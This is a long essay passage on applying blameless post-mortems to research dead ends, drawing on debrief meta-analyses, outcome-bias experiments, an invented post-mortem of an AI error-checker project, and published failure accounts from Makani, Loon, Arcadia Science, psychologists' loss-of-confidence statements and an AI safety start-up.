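*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants in total. People who held debriefs did better than control groups by 0.67 standard deviations on average, and the effect was similar for individuals and teams. If performance is normally distributed, the average participant with a debrief did better than about 75% of those without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25%. That figure seems to be the move from the control group's 50th percentile to its 75th,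 and it doesn't mean that people did 25% more work or made 25% fewer mistakes.

A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies and found a slightly larger average effect, about 0.8 standard deviations. It probably includes many of the same experiments as the earlier one, so the two results are not fully independent.

This effect is large for something that takes a team perhaps an hour, and it is the best evidence that reviewing one's own work improves later work. However, according to an evidence summary from the Australian Catholic University, the earlier meta-analysis mixed randomized and non-randomized studies of varying quality, and their results differed greatly. The samples were also small, averaging about 46 people. A group that starts holding debriefs might therefore gain much less than the average, or nothing.

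The more serious limitation for blameless post-mortems is that the experiments compared people who held a debrief with people who didn't. A company needs to know whether a blameless debrief works better than one in which the boss finds fault. AHRQ's guidance for hospitals, *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, tells leaders to avoid blaming any individual in a debrief. If most debriefs follow such advice, the average effect describes debriefs that were already fairly blameless, and it doesn't show how much smaller the benefit would have been with blame.

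People in an experiment also risk little by admitting a mistake, since their pay and careers seldom depend on the task. Fear could matter much more in a workplace where they do. In that case, the experiments would be weak evidence about debriefs in which people are afraid to speak, and a company might have to promise not to punish people before it could get any of the benefit.

### Evidence from software companies

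Blameless post-mortems are most common at software companies, but the evidence from those companies is weaker than the evidence from hospitals. In its book on site reliability engineering, Google credits its investment in post-mortem culture with fewer outages and a better experience for users, but gives no numbers. During the same years, Google also automated much of its operations and hired engineers to make its services more reliable, so it would be difficult even for Google to tell which change had prevented an outage.

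DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now part of Google, surveys people who work in software. Respondents say how often their team releases software and how quickly it recovers from failures. They also rate their agreement with statements about the team's culture, including that people aren't punished for bringing bad news. Respondents who describe more open cultures tend to report better team performance.

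The surveys cover many companies, which makes them more informative than one company's opinion of itself. But each respondent describes both the culture and the performance, usually at the same time, and someone who likes their team may rate both too highly. Good performance could also produce the culture, since a team whose service rarely fails has few occasions to blame anyone.

The culture score also combines several things, such as cooperation between departments and openness to new ideas. A team could score highly without ever writing a post-mortem, or could write one after every outage and still punish people. The DORA surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that openness and effectiveness often occur together, but only weak evidence that a blameless post-mortem would make a particular team more effective.

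## What counts as a failure in research, and a post-mortem of one worked through

Most of the failures described so far were visible on the day they happened. A pilot flew below a safe altitude, a nurse gave the wrong drug, or a server crashed. When a research group gives up on an idea, there is often no such event. This is one of several reasons Google's template doesn't fit a dead end very well, and each requires a change in the routine.

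### How a dead end differs from an outage

Engineers can usually say when an outage began. According to Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, new software releases triggered 37% of the outages in a sample of thousands from 2010 to 2017, and configuration changes triggered another 31%. Only 5% came from performance decay, the category most like a research dead end. But research projects tend to fade. Meetings get shorter, someone starts helping another team, and a year later the work is missing from the plan.

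Without a clear moment of failure, a research group has to choose which events will trigger a post-mortem, and it should choose them in advance, as Google does. These could include a project that disappears from the research agenda, a written forecast that the group misses, and a published result that fails to replicate. The group could also set a minimum size, say three researcher-months of work, so that it doesn't have to write up every failed experiment.

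An outage also has an obvious end, when services, in Google's words, "return to their normal operating conditions". Its impact is the difference between those conditions and what users got. Nobody knows what four researchers should normally have found after a year, so the group has to write its own baseline before it starts, stating what it expects to find, by what date, with what probability, and which result would make it stop. It can then count the researcher-months lost to a dead end. Forecasts about research are often wrong, so a missed forecast should start a review but not decide its conclusion.

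Operations engineers expect some failures too. A Google engineer's slides for SRE MUC (2023), a reliability engineering meetup, include the company maxim that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything. But engineers expect each individual release to work, whereas researchers often expect most of their attempts to fail. Novo Nordisk reports in *the story of semaglutide*, its own account of the drug sold as Ozempic, that semaglutide was compound number 217 and that the previous 216 hadn't worked well enough. Writing a post-mortem for each of those would have been absurd, so a research group should write about whole lines of work. Its action items should help it get the next answer sooner, since a group that tried to prevent every negative result would have to stop asking uncertain questions.

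The causes of a dead end are also harder to reconstruct. Google's engineers can build a timeline in minutes from logs and chat messages. A research project goes wrong through months of judgments about whether a weak result is promising, and those aren't logged automatically. A useful timeline shows how likely each person thought success was at each stage, and why. The group should take this from notes made at the time wherever it can, because hindsight bias will have altered people's memories. If everyone on a project writes down their estimated probability of success once a month, the group will have most of what it needs for the post-mortem.

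The last difference is that an engineer who causes an outage can truthfully say the software should not have allowed it, while a researcher whose idea failed usually proposed it, argued for it in the grant application, and may be known for it. Moving attention from the person to the system doesn't help much when the main finding is that the idea was wrong, and removing names is pointless when everyone knows whose idea it was. It would help to have somebody from outside the project lead the review, as Etsy does. It would also help to treat the decision to try the idea separately from the idea itself, so that a researcher can agree that the idea failed without agreeing that it was foolish to try.

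### Four kinds of failure

"The project failed" can describe very different histories, with different remedies.

| Kind of failure | What happened | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A sound bet that lost | The question mattered, the odds justified the cost, the group did the work well and stopped in time, and the answer was no | Publish the result |
| An execution error | A bug, bad data or a poor test gave a wrong answer or none | Fix the method; the question may still be open |
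| Stopping too late | The group continued after the evidence justified stopping | Agree on stopping points and who checks them |
| A badly chosen question | No answer would have been much use, or somebody had already answered it | Review questions before starting |

These can occur together, as when a project begins as a sound bet but the group stops it too late. A badly chosen question can be hard to recognize, because the group may achieve everything it set out to do and only later notice that nobody needed the result. If the group could have known this at the start, all of the effort was avoidable.

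Edmondson, who found more recorded drug errors in better-led hospital units, later ranked reasons for failure by how much blame they deserve. *Learning from Failure*, a summary by the medical education site LITFL, lists failed hypothesis tests and exploratory experiments near the end of the ranking, where many of the activities deserve praise. A reasonable risk that didn't work out belongs there too. But calling a whole project an experiment doesn't make everything in it praiseworthy, since a team can test a good hypothesis with broken code.

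Edmondson also asked executives what share of the failures in their organizations deserved blame. According to Psych Safety's *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, they estimated that 2–5% were blameworthy but that people treated 70–90% as blameworthy. LITFL gives similar percentages without mentioning that they are estimates. Nobody counted the failures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that managers often know they are blaming people unfairly.

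### Judging a decision by its result

To tell a sound bet from a badly chosen question, a group has to judge the decision without being influenced by its result. People find this difficult even when they have all the relevant facts, a tendency called outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias in that it persists when the judge knows exactly how likely each result was.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated the effect by telling people the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded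 and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed the outcome hadn't affected their ratings, though all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77. These effects are larger than in the original, but the sizes aren't strictly comparable because the replication used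 a single story and a different design.

Only 44 participants in the replication also said that outcomes shouldn't count, and even they showed the bias. The average answer was well over 4 on a scale where 5 meant that outcomes definitely should count. A group that wants to judge decisions by what people knew at the time therefore has to explain and agree on that rule first, and even then its members won't follow it reliably.

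Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments resembles a funder's choice. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card worth $20 to each. One deck was ordinary and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate drew a black card from the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. Switching was reasonable because the black card suggested that the mystery deck was poor, but 12 students became less willing to let the classmate choose next time and 3 became more willing. When the classmate won with the mystery deck, switched anyway and won again, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing, although leaving a deck that had just produced a red card was the worse decision.

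In practice, funders don't have all the facts. Baron and Hershey accept that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because a failure makes it more likely that there were warning signs. A group that publishes what it knew at each stage gives its funder better evidence than the result alone. Publishing favours groups that made sound decisions, and it gives groups that ignored clear evidence a reason to keep their records private.

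Baron and Hershey suggest re-examining a bad decision from the point of view of the person who made it, and the Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) gave its staff similar advice for case reviews. A group can go further by asking colleagues to judge a decision before they learn the result.

### Eighteen months on a checker

In this invented example, four researchers try to train a small language model, the checker, to find mistakes in a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems. They plant one error in each solution and count how many the checker catches. A simple rule that flags the step where the larger model's confidence was lowest catches 55% of the errors. The team hopes the checker will catch 70%.

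In month 6, the checker catches 61% of the errors in 200 solutions, six points more than the rule. The margin of error on that gain is about ten points, so the checker could be no better than the rule or could already be close to the goal. In month 10, the team tests the checker on 2,000 new solutions, and it catches 54% of the errors. The margin is now about three points, and larger versions of the checker do no better. The team still continues until month 18, when the grant ends.

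The project uses 4 × 18 = 72 researcher-months. The avoidable part is:

avoidable effort = researchers × (month they stopped − month the evidence justified stopping)

= 4 × (18 − 10) = 32 researcher-months

The count leaves out the four months after the disappointing result in month 6, because the team was still finding out whether the checker worked and had no good reason to stop until it knew. Counting from month 6 would give 4 × (18 − 6) = 48 researcher-months, but only hindsight would justify including the extra 16.

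The figure of 32 is right only if all four could have moved to useful work immediately. If they had needed a month to finish and write up their results, the avoidable effort would be 28. The group should state such assumptions but doesn't need to settle them precisely, because over a third of the project was avoidable either way.

### The group's post-mortem

A researcher from another team leads the review and owns the document. All four members of the project contribute, and the group circulates it three weeks after the project ends.

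We tried to train a small model to find errors in a larger model's mathematics, but it did no better than a simple rule. The project took 72 researcher-months, 32 of them after the evidence justified stopping.

We held this post-mortem because the project left our agenda in month 18. We had forecast that the checker would catch 70% of errors by month 12. Missing that forecast should have triggered a review, but checking forecasts was nobody's job.

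Timeline of beliefs: The estimates come from notes of our monthly meetings, except those for month 14, which we gave from memory.

| Month | What we knew | Our lowest and highest estimates of success | What we decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A similar checker had worked on short problems | 30% and 50% | Start, with a goal of 70% |
| 6 | 61% against 55% on 200 solutions | 25% and 60% | Build a larger test |
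| 10 | 54% against 55% on 2,000 solutions; larger checkers no better | 5% and 30% | Continue, because the project lead suspected a fault in the new test |
| 14 | A rebuilt test gave the same result | 3% and 10% | Use the rest of the grant to try other training methods |
| 18 | No training method had helped | Below 5% for all of us | Stop |

To determine when stopping was justified, the reviewer gave three researchers from other teams our notes up to month 6, without telling them how the project ended. Two would have continued. The reviewer then gave them the notes up to month 10, including the lead's doubts about the test. All three would have stopped or spent no more than two weeks checking the test. We have therefore counted avoidable effort from month 10.

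Contributing factors:

- Our plan had a goal but didn't specify a result that would end the project. In month 10 we discussed how to repair the test and never discussed stopping.
- The project lead had proposed the idea and also chaired the meeting that decided whether to continue.
- We assumed that the funder would want unspent money back if we stopped early. Nobody asked.
- Two of us had no other project to join, and worried about our contracts.

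On these problems, checkers of three sizes caught no more errors than the simple rule. We didn't test other subjects or solutions longer than a page. We planted all the errors ourselves, so the experiment would be worth repeating if someone had a large set of naturally occurring ones.

We learned that our 200-solution test was too small to tell a six-point gain from no gain. If we had run the larger test in month 6, we might have had our answer four months earlier.

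Action items:

| Action | Owner | Due | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a stopping result to every project plan | Research director | Next planning round | Every current plan has one |
| Choose someone outside each project to check its forecasts and chair the review if it misses one | Research manager | One month | Each project has a named checker |
| Ask our funders whether we may move money between projects | Operations manager | Two weeks | We have written answers |
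| Publish the method, data and results | A member of the project | Six weeks | The note is public |

The document follows Google's advice where it fits, with one owner, numbers for the impact, and action items that anyone can check. The timeline of beliefs and the test with outside readers are additions for research. The test uses only three readers, and in a small field it may be hard to find three who haven't already heard how the project ended.

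Based on this record, the group had good reason to work on the checker for ten months, but then stopped too late. The small test in month 6 was a mild execution error that may have led to up to 16 researcher-months of extra work. Judging the project in hindsight would add the same number to the avoidable effort, but for a different reason. The group could have designed a better test, which is a useful lesson for its next project. But it had no evidence in month 6 that justified stopping, so those researcher-months don't count as avoidable effort.

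The project lead's role also appears twice in the document, once for suspecting a fault in the test and once for chairing the meeting. Both facts contributed to the result, and the action items would be hard to understand without them. The substitution test is more useful here than the question of whether the lead was stubborn, which the review leaves out. Many researchers would have wanted to check for a faulty test before giving up an idea they had proposed.

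### An idea abandoned too early

The table of failures has no row for a group that stops too soon. The drug company Pfizer may have stopped too soon with GLP-1, the hormone that semaglutide imitates. *Ozempic Sat Unused for Decades*, a newsletter post by quoththeraven, describes the case, relying on an account by Jeffrey Flier, a member of the start-up team that produced a version of the hormone in the late 1980s. Pfizer sponsored human trials, which confirmed that this version lowered blood glucose. But Pfizer's leaders concluded that there would never be another injectable treatment for diabetes besides insulin. They gave the team a year to find a different way to deliver the drug and then ended the agreement with the start-up.

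Other companies persisted. The natural hormone has a half-life of one to two minutes in the blood, and *The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs*, a history of the field, describes how a team at Novo Nordisk, led by Lotte Knudsen by 1995, set out to make a stable version. The first approved drug to act on the same receptor was exenatide, an injected copy of a molecule in Gila monster venom. US regulators approved it in April 2005, according to the review *For Weight Loss*.

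Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is a reason to be cautious about calling Pfizer's decision terrible. They described people choosing between gambles and then revealed what the rejected gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the same choice about 5 points higher when the rejected gamble would have done badly. The result the person actually got had about twice that effect. Researchers seldom learn what an abandoned idea would have produced, but when another group makes it work, everyone finds out, and the original decision looks worse than it did at the time.

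Pfizer knew that the hormone worked in people and broke down within minutes, and it had no assurance that anyone could fix that. A commenter in *Pfizer ended up passing on my GLP-1 work*, a forum thread about Flier's account, called the choice to stop the kind of decision that companies make every day with incomplete information and immense costs. That is a fair defence of stopping, but a weaker one of the reason Pfizer gave, which was that patients would never accept another injection. This was a forecast about the market, and Flier says the company never explained it. In a post-mortem at the time, Pfizer could have recorded that belief and examined the basis for it.

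A group should therefore add stopping too early to its list of failures, though it will rarely be confident that a particular case belongs there. Avoidable effort can't measure what is lost by stopping too early, because it counts only work that went on too long. A group judged on avoidable effort alone would have an incentive to give up at the first bad result.

The more practical protection is to record why the group stopped and what would make the idea worth trying again, as the checker's post-mortem does. Google describes post-mortems as letters to future team members and warns that they can learn the wrong lesson from a poor one. "Checkers don't work" would be a wrong lesson if the group had tested only three sizes on one kind of problem.

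### A failure that only outsiders can see

Suppose the same group had earlier published a test of whether language models answer honestly. Other researchers use it widely, and the group considers it one of its successes. Two years later, an outside laboratory reports that longer answers get higher scores whether or not they are honest. The group replies that the criticism is exaggerated and keeps developing the test.

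None of the group's own records would show a failure. The project is still on the agenda and has met its forecasts. The trigger for failed replications might apply, but the group could argue that the laboratory had reinterpreted its result rather than failed to reproduce it.

Google's triggers for a post-mortem are a partial solution because they include monitoring failures and requests from anyone with a stake in the incident. ontitansshoulder's reading notes, *Google SRE Book*, add that post-mortems are even more valuable when an incident didn't alert the engineer on call, because the missing alert probably points to a gap in the monitoring. A research group could let outsiders request a post-mortem and promise them a written answer within a month. The outsiders may be mistaken, so the group should be free to refuse if it publishes its reasons.

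If the group agreed to a review, it could still classify the failure using the four categories. If a simple check for answer length would have revealed the problem before publication, the group made an execution error. If the test would have been useless even without the flaw, the group chose the question badly. If the group kept developing the test after the criticism had become convincing, it also stopped too late.

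Calculating avoidable effort, though, only works if the group eventually stops. Until it does, the test doesn't count as a dead end and its avoidable effort is recorded as zero, so a group that never abandoned anything would have a perfect record. Reviewers can avoid this by also calculating a provisional figure for projects that outsiders have challenged, counting from the date when the evidence became convincing.

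They would also need to count other people's time. If two laboratories each spent five researcher-months building on the flawed test after that date, the field lost ten researcher-months that don't appear in the group's accounts. The group may not know that those laboratories exist, and the laboratories may not want to announce that they wasted their time.

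## Research organizations outside AI safety that disclosed their failures

The checker's post-mortem is fictional, but some organizations have published real accounts of research that failed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, let the staff of two closed projects publish what they had learned. Arcadia Science, a biology company, writes up the projects it stops and explains why. In psychology, a group of researchers signed statements explaining why they no longer trusted findings they had published. Most of these people waited until disclosure could do them little harm.

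### Makani's energy kites

Kitesurfers founded Makani in 2006 to generate wind power without towers. Its kites were aircraft on long tethers that flew in loops across the wind while rotors on the wing generated electricity and sent it down the tether. The largest, the M600, had a wingspan of 85 feet, and its designers wanted it to produce 600 kilowatts. The chief executive, Fort Felker, announced the end of the project on 18 February 2020 in *A Long and Windy Road*.

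Seven months later, Echeverri, Fricke and colleagues (2020) published *The Energy Kite*, three volumes on the work, along with the control software, the logs of every crosswind flight and a pledge to let anyone use Makani's patents. The four named authors wrote on behalf of about 200 people who had worked on the project over 13 years.

Makani's report discloses that the M600 kite's best ten-minute average was 196 kilowatts, about a third of the target, and that only 696 of its 3,630 loops produced more power than they used. Makani lost four of the kites in flight. The chapter on design acknowledges "rosy assumptions" about how much lift an untested wing shape would produce. The designers also made the tail too small because they hadn't allowed for the rotors slowing the air that reaches it.

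Makani's first flight at sea, off Norway in August 2019, ended in a crash. The kite had finished its loops and was hovering when its tether lost tension. It rolled out of control and fell into the North Sea. Without naming a culprit, Makani's investigators listed several contributing factors, including a badly handled GPS error that left the kite too high, the rocking of the floating platform, and a simulator that hadn't predicted how quickly the kite could roll.

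Echeverri's chapter on flight testing says there had been "numerous and frequent" signs of the roll problem, some of them on a smaller model in 2013. Pilots often had to take manual control to stop a roll. She explains that the team was slow to deal with the problem partly because the lines attaching the kite to its tether were supposed to keep it steady without active control, and the team was reluctant to complicate that design. This short second story is more useful to the next designer than a remark that somebody ignored the warnings.

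The same chapter also discusses the team's decisions. Makani went from a 20-kilowatt kite straight to the 600-kilowatt M600 without methodically testing how the smaller one flew in different winds. Echeverri asks whether that was too fast and concludes that nobody can know. The team also flew with slats, extra surfaces along the front of the wing, before it understood how stable the kite was. The slats made the kite less stable, and they were on the M600 that broke up in the air during a later test.

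Echeverri concludes that the bold approach was appropriate overall, because climate change was urgent and funding came in short cycles. She may be right, but she had joined Makani straight from university ten years earlier. Outside readers who saw only the records up to each decision, like those in the checker's review, would have been better placed to judge.

The decision to stop gets much less attention. The introduction says only that the owners chose to end the funding in early 2020. In his foreword, Felker adds that the business case was too weak to attract more investment, while ordinary wind turbines were becoming cheaper and more reliable. Turbines had been improving for years, but neither passage says when the owners could first have seen that the kites would not catch up. Without that date, readers cannot estimate how much of the effort was avoidable.

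The third volume of Makani's *The Energy Kite* contains presentations that the engineers prepared after selected flights between 2016 and 2019, as well as the full investigation of the Norwegian crash. The engineers made these for each other while the project was still running, so they show what the team believed before it knew how the project would end.

### Loon's balloons

Loon was a plan by X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects, to provide internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. Work on it lasted about nine years. Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues published Loon's lessons under their own names in *Loon Library* (August 2021) and allowed anyone to copy them. X's *The Loon Collection* adds data from nearly 2,100 flights, the last in May 2021.

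X describes the library as a catalogue of technical, operational and scientific insights, from the design of the balloons to how the team ran them. It should be more useful for building a balloon than for understanding why Alphabet funded the project for nine years and then stopped.

X's brief official explanation is that Loon's path to commercial viability "proved much longer and riskier than hoped". A year earlier, Echeverri (2020) had written in *Sharing Makani with the world*, a post on X's website, that Makani's road to commercialization "proved longer and riskier than we hoped". Both statements may well be true, but they could describe almost any hardware project that a company has closed, so another company can't learn much from them.

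An outside case study of Loon in Peru, by the Reach Alliance, is more specific. The balloons proved useful for a short time during natural disasters there, but the company couldn't turn that success into a permanent service for rural areas. The study attributes this to the difficulty of keeping governments, competitors and other parties in agreement once an emergency had passed, which a more reliable balloon would not have solved.

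Taara, another X project, now uses the optical links that engineers first developed to connect Loon's balloons to one another, according to X's *Keeping Loon's Legacy Aloft*.

### Arcadia's icebox

Arcadia Science looks for useful inventions in nature, such as molecules that might become drugs. When it stops a project, it publishes the work in a collection called the icebox. In *Announcing an Anti-announcement*, the company invited other scientists to take over anything in the icebox and listed eight tags for its reasons for stopping. Three are for missing technology, expertise or equipment. Two are for a poor fit with the company's strategy or with the market. The others are for projects that would need massive resources, reached a dead end, or had answered their question.

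The tags help an outsider judge whether a project is worth reviving. If Arcadia lacked the equipment for a project, a laboratory that has it might succeed, but it should be more careful with a project marked as a dead end. However, the eight tags don't cover execution errors or stopping too late, two of the four kinds of failure in the previous section. These two are probably the most embarrassing to admit.

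Arcadia Science's *Icebox is a science-sharing strategy designed to encourage risk-taking* (2023) reports that in the first year, 11 of the company's first 34 publications were about stopped projects. These had received about 8,000 views, and two outside groups had arranged to receive research materials. In a staff survey answered by 72% of the company's scientists, most employees said they liked the icebox, and several wrote that they had become less afraid of failure.

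Those answers came from 21 scientists and some of their colleagues, who were all responding to their own employer about an idea it favoured. Staff also seemed to like the icebox more than they had at first, but the small change could have been due to chance. Two transfers of materials are stronger evidence because they show that someone outside the company wanted the work.

Who decides to stop a project may matter more than the publication. In 7 of 12 responses, the lead scientist had made the decision, and Arcadia wants that share to rise because it believes the people doing the work can judge it best. Those people know the most about the work, but they are also the most attached to it, like the project lead in the checker example. Arcadia gives new ideas a trial of two or three months, which leaves less time for anyone to become attached.

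Arcadia also advises that organizations copying the icebox get all contributors to agree on why a project stopped. This makes the document clearer but may remove some of the most useful information. If one scientist had doubts in the third month and another still believes in the idea, a reader can learn more from their disagreement than from an explanation they both accept.

### Five years of looking for a drug in ticks

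Arcadia Science's *Lessons from our approach to bioprospecting in ticks* (2025) explains why the company gave up on its Trove project after nearly five years. Ticks can feed on a person for days without being noticed, and the company set up Trove to find out whether they produce something that suppresses itching. The report comes closer than any of the others here to a post-mortem of a research dead end.

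The scientists made extracts from ticks, separated them into groups of molecules, and tested each group by measuring how much mice scratched. They then divided the promising groups further and tested again. This narrowed about 20,000 molecules to fewer than 100 candidates. The scientists still believe ticks contain something that relieves itching, but they never identified the molecule.

The report identifies several decisions that made success less likely:

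- The team relied on the scratching test, which was slow, expensive and erratic, for a method that needed many rounds of testing. It began looking for other tests too late and never found one that worked.
- It kept its options open between proteins and small molecules but hired and equipped itself mainly for proteins. The promising extracts turned out to contain small molecules, which are much harder to identify.
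- It trusted published findings about itching that it later couldn't reproduce. When the scientists discussed their results with specialists, they learned of disputes that the published papers hadn't mentioned.

For each of these, the company describes what it should have done, such as listing the published claims it depended on and checking them first, or requiring at least one fast test that needed little material. Groups that don't study ticks can use this advice too.

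The report has no timeline. Arcadia writes that many of its pivotal realizations "came too late" but doesn't date any of them, so a reader can't tell whether Trove was a sound project that took five years to fail or one that should have ended in its second year. The report also omits what the project cost and how likely the team thought success was along the way. Arcadia claims to have tried every reasonable option, which is hard to reconcile with its list of things it should have checked at the start.

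### Psychologists who stopped believing their own results

In 2016, the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses" that she had reported in a well-known paper, and disclosed new details about how she had done the research. Her statement inspired Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues to ask other psychologists to make similar statements, which they reported in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021). Each statement had to concern the main result of a study that had reported something new. The author had to have lost confidence in that result because of a problem in the methods or theory, rather than a failed replication by someone else, and had to accept responsibility for the problem.

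That last condition made the project a hard test because it excluded the easier confessions. The organizers received statements on six studies between December 2017 and July 2018, and on seven more after posting a draft of their article. Two of the three organizers, Christopher Chabris and Tal Yarkoni, contributed two of the thirteen statements.

Chabris disclosed that in a 1992 experiment on how chess masters recognize positions, he and his co-author tried different rules for discarding unusual data and picked an uncommon one that gave the result they expected. He also reported that they had refused a reviewer's request for about ten more analyses because so many would make the statistics meaningless. They therefore couldn't claim, as many researchers of that period could, that they hadn't understood the danger of running many analyses.

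Seven of the thirteen statements described some version of this problem, in which researchers have so many choices in analysing their data that they can find an effect by chance. Rohrer and colleagues stress that this can happen without anyone intending to mislead. Readers of the original papers could hardly have detected it, since only the people who ran the discarded analyses knew about them.

The project also included an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed:

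| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| Had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings | 44% |
| Weren't sure whether they had | 14% |
| Of the cases reported, those on the public record | 17% |

If the 17% applies to everyone who had lost confidence, about 24 of some 139 people had made their doubts public. Most of them had done so in a later paper, a talk or a social media post with no link to the original article. The organizers recruited people through social media and mailing lists, and those with doubts about their work may have been more likely to respond, so the 44% probably shouldn't be applied to scientists in general.

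About 12% of survey respondents, or around 38 people, had a case that would have met the project's strict conditions. That is about three times the number of statements the project received from all of psychology, although some of the 38 worked in other fields.

The respondents who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

| Reason for not making the doubts public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% |
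| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish | 25% |
| Didn't know how best to explain it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

Fear for one's reputation comes last, which is the most important result for anyone hoping that blameless norms will increase disclosure. A promise not to punish people would do little for someone who isn't sure the finding is wrong or who thinks nobody cares. Some respondents may have reported uncertainty rather than admit fear, even anonymously. But a standard template and somewhere to send it could remove two practical obstacles, the lack of a suitable place to disclose a problem and the lack of a known way to explain it.

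Corrections also have to reach the people who rely on the original claim. One of the thirteen papers had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames were more likely to be managers. In January 2018, a large German weekly repeated the finding, although the researchers had already published a correction. When someone told the journalist about the correction, she corrected her article within a month.

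### Whether science punishes people who admit error

Rohrer and colleagues suspect that researchers exaggerate the danger to their reputations. Psychologists reacted positively to the project, and to Carney and several others who had publicly questioned their own work. But people who expect a friendly reception are more likely to come forward, and psychology had already spent several years debating its unreliable results. A researcher in a less self-critical field might be treated worse. Rohrer and colleagues consider it unclear how much, if at all, retracting one's own paper damages a reputation.

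A retraction looks the same to outsiders whatever the reason for it, and most retractions follow misconduct, so a researcher who withdraws a paper because of an honest mistake may look like a fraud. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine took that risk after a colleague who wanted to use their data in a workshop noticed a flaw in their analysis of women's preferences for make-up. They checked it for a couple of days, agreed that the main result no longer held, and immediately asked the journal to retract the paper.

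Rohrer and colleagues suggest a separate label, such as "voluntary withdrawal", for cases like this. Comparisons of careers after retraction also need to separate honest errors from fraud, because averaging the two would make admitting a mistake look more damaging than it is.

Admitting an error can also set a researcher back even when nobody disapproves. Writing a correction takes time away from writing a new paper, which colleagues are more likely to count as a contribution. Journals can be slow to publish corrections, and some don't publish them at all. A university that never punished honest errors would still discourage corrections if it promoted people only for new findings.

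### After the money had stopped

None of these organizations copied the whole routine of a blameless post-mortem, but each had some parts of it.

| Case | Protection | Timing | Who examined the failure | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makani | The owners gave permission to publish | Seven months after the closure | The team's own engineers | Public, with software and flight data |
| Loon | Permission to publish, after the company had closed | Three months after the last flight | The library's named authors | Public, with flight data |
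| Arcadia | The company celebrates stopped projects | After each project, while the company continues | The company's own staff | Public, sorted by reason, open to comments |
| Loss-of-Confidence Project | No promise from employers; authors gained a publication | Up to 25 years after the original paper | The authors of the original papers | A journal article, with longer statements online |

The most consistent gap is in the column on who examined the failure. Mostly, people explained their own work, without the neutral facilitator that Etsy recommends. They often covered the technical causes well but were weak on awkward questions, such as who wanted to stop and when. An outsider would be more likely to ask Arcadia what year it came to its realizations.

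Timing probably explains much of the candour. By September 2020, Makani had no investors to reassure or competitors to fear. Echeverri had already joined another team at X, so publishing the report couldn't put the job it described at risk. Chabris described his chess experiment about 25 years after publishing it. These people still had reputations to protect, and their openness deserves credit, but their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a team that admitted the same things while asking for another year's funding.

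Waiting also made the reports less useful as warnings. In 2016, Makani's engineers were writing presentations on the lessons from their flights, which Makani released in 2020. Anyone designing a similar kite in the meantime could have repeated the mistakes. A company with competitors has a commercial reason to wait, but a group doing research for the public benefit may not.

Arcadia is the partial exception, because its scientists publish their failures while they still work there. They can do so because the company, which decides their next project, has announced that it counts stopped projects as successes.

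## What alignment groups disclose about their own dead ends

Alignment groups also publish accounts of work they have given up. Most are single posts on LessWrong or the related Effective Altruism Forum, written without a template. Readers can compare them by looking for six items in each: the original aim, the timeline, the people or money used, the contributing factors, what others should avoid, and what the group changed.

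### Accounts by founders and organizers

The start-up Coordinal Research tried to automate AI safety research. A researcher would type a request, such as repeating a published experiment with one change, and the system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report. The founder began in autumn 2024, parted with two co-founders, and published a post-mortem in 2026 after Coefficient Giving turned down a request for $1 million.

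The post-mortem gives unusually detailed figures. An investor put in $125,000 in 2025, and the founder was also spending about $5,000 a month from savings. Early in 2026, the founder spent about $30,000 on computing to improve the system's scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Within a month, the average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 is the score of the benchmark's reference solutions. But a friend who tried the app in February couldn't work out how to use it, and the founder decided to stop unless someone funded the work.

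The founder's one-line summary is "Tried too much with too little, with a little too much ego." This is a first story because it attributes the failure to a personal flaw. The list of lessons does the same, using "I should have" five times.

The chronology at the end supplies much of the second story. In the lessons, the founder regrets having been too frugal, but the reasons for the frugality appear only in the chronology. The founders held on to their money because they didn't know whether they would change direction, whether one of them, a Canadian, could legally work for the company, or how much computing they would need before the next round of fundraising. Saving money was sensible under those conditions.

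In one of the lessons, the founder wishes the RE-Bench work had started six to ten months earlier. But the version name of the language model behind those results dates it to May 2025, so the model didn't exist ten months before the work started.

Some of the causes were outside the founder's control. AI companies released tools that did much of what Coordinal was building, and the founder warns other small groups to expect the same. The founder also warns that a grant too small for the job may be worse than none, because it keeps someone trying without enough money to succeed. The founder showed the two co-founders the post before publishing it and chose not to describe why they had parted. This was considerate, but it is the largest gap in the account because it leaves out two of the main events.

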